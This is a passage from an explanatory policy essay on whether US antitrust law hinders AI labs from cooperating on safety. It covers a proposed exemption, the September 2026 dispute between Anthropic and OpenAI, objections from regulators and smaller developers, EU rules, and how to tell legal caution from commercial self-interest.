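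A company using the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of its action served another purpose. It would also need internal controls on how its staff used what they learned. Even then, the government could ask a court to stop the cooperation if it could show that the cooperation would probably increase the risks overall, for example because a shared safeguard encouraged labs to race faster.

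The single-purpose requirement might worry lawyers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google want to stop Chinese companies from distilling their models partly because distillation costs them sales. A plaintiff could argue that this commercial motive is a substantial part of the exchange, and the labs would have to prove otherwise.

Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the defence bill earlier in the year. Congress was still negotiating the final bill on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any proposal that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again.

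### The dispute of September 2026

On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on labs to slow development of their most advanced models, and suggested a limited antitrust waiver so they could work together on safety. Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been discussing safety for several weeks and didn't need a waiver. He compared their work to airlines helping each other with safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

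The two companies may disagree less than it seems. Amodei wanted labs to coordinate how fast they advance, which carries the most legal risk of the four acts. Lehane gave no details of the three companies' talks, but their planned standards body would deal mainly with testing, which can be legal under the rule of reason. Labs may be able to agree on tests without a waiver, as Lehane says, but still need one to slow down together, as Amodei says.

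Infocom reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI developer Cohere, objected that the leading labs' calls for stricter safety could help them keep their lead by letting them write the rules for everyone else. Suppose the leaders agree on a safety test that costs $50 million per model. Testing one model would cost a lab with $10 billion in revenue 0.5% of that revenue, but it would cost a newcomer with $100 million 50%. If large customers then refused to buy untested models, the newcomer might have to leave the market even if its model was safe.

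Gomez has an interest in lighter rules, but antitrust experts share his concern. One expert consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Most of the experts it consulted opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. The concern applies much less to warnings about jailbreaks, which would help Cohere if it received them. An exemption would let the larger labs share these warnings with smaller companies, but would not require them to.

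Federal officials were also sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He had voted against withdrawing the guidelines in 2024, so he is unlikely to oppose all cooperation between competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said on 17 September that any leading lab with a concern could have a meeting, but that none had asked for one. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that the department was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI.

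*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by early October AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. Neither federal antitrust agency appears to have issued guidance on AI safety cooperation since then, or to have brought a case against labs for cooperating on it.

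A private lawsuit came sooner. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay, that a lawsuit accused the four companies of agreeing to slow AI development and so harming paying subscribers. The suit doesn't prove they made such an agreement. But private plaintiffs may sue over safety cooperation that regulators accept, as Mondaq notes, so friendly words from Woodward would not fully protect the labs.

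### The position in Europe

The European Union also bans agreements that restrict competition, but allows those that bring enough benefit if buyers get a fair share of it and the restriction is necessary. A 2023 regulation automatically exempts some joint research if the competitors' combined market share is at most 25% when they begin. It does not protect agreements to limit output. The regulation's preamble says that joint research is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills, as Alder and Birch would when each has a trick the other lacks. A US waiver would not bind European authorities, so labs that sell in both places would still need to satisfy EU law before agreeing to slow down.

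### Law or self-interest

The strongest evidence that antitrust law holds labs back concerns distillation. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum told Congress that its members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation. He said they had not discussed how to counter it, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. If the members all lose sales to distillation, they have a commercial reason to cooperate against it, so self-interest alone doesn't easily explain why they would avoid discussing how to do so.

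Officials had given the labs some reason for caution. In April, soon after news of the labs' exchange about distillation, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division declined to comment on it but said his staff monitored information sharing in AI, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

Just Security also reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' concerns in off-the-record meetings. An engineer who needs legal approval before phoning a counterpart at another lab may not bother, whereas the steel engineers called each other directly. However, this evidence comes from people who want the law changed. Meserole speaks for the companies that would benefit, and the Just Security article was written by people who helped the sponsors with the Schiff–Banks bill. Employees may also find it easier to blame lawyers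 than to admit that their company doesn't want to help a competitor.

The agreements labs have already made are evidence that antitrust law doesn't prevent all sharing. Six companies signed the Forum's information-sharing agreement in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models a few months later. Companies of this size are unlikely to have done either without legal advice, so their lawyers presumably thought a carefully limited exchange was lawful. The law may still have made the exchanges narrower or slower than the engineers wanted.

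Antitrust law is an even weaker explanation for what labs fail to publish. A lab can publish a safety technique, announce an accident or explain its cause without a rival's consent. Antitrust law did not require OpenAI to withhold the amount of training behind GPT-5.4 Thinking, or Google to say nothing about its models' breaches until a newspaper asked. The Forum could also publish how many warnings its members exchange without revealing anyone's prices or plans.

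Antitrust law and self-interest can together prevent a joint slowdown. Suppose Alder and Birch would both like to give the government 90 days to examine a new model, but each would lose customers by waiting alone. A contract committing both to wait would solve the problem, but they don't sign one because they fear antitrust law. A waiver could remove that fear and make the agreement possible.

Self-interest therefore probably explains most of what labs don't publish. The law is a more plausible obstacle to quick private exchanges between engineers, and a serious one to agreements between labs to delay. If Congress granted an antitrust waiver, outsiders could in principle test this by checking whether labs began to share more. An advocate of the Schiff–Banks bill at the campaign group Encode AI argued that companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent" once the legal risk was gone (Office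 of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026).

Under the bill as written, though, outsiders would see little of the result, because companies could exchange warnings without notifying anyone and the Justice Department would have to keep their notices about joint delays secret. To learn whether the waiver had worked, outsiders would need the Forum to publish how many warnings its members exchanged before and after the change, with those about distillation counted separately. If only warnings about distillation increased, the law had probably been holding back cooperation that protects sales. If warnings about other dangers increased too, it had probably been holding back safety work as well. If nothing changed, self-interest would be the more likely reason companies hadn't shared more, unless the burden of proof had left their lawyers as cautious as before.
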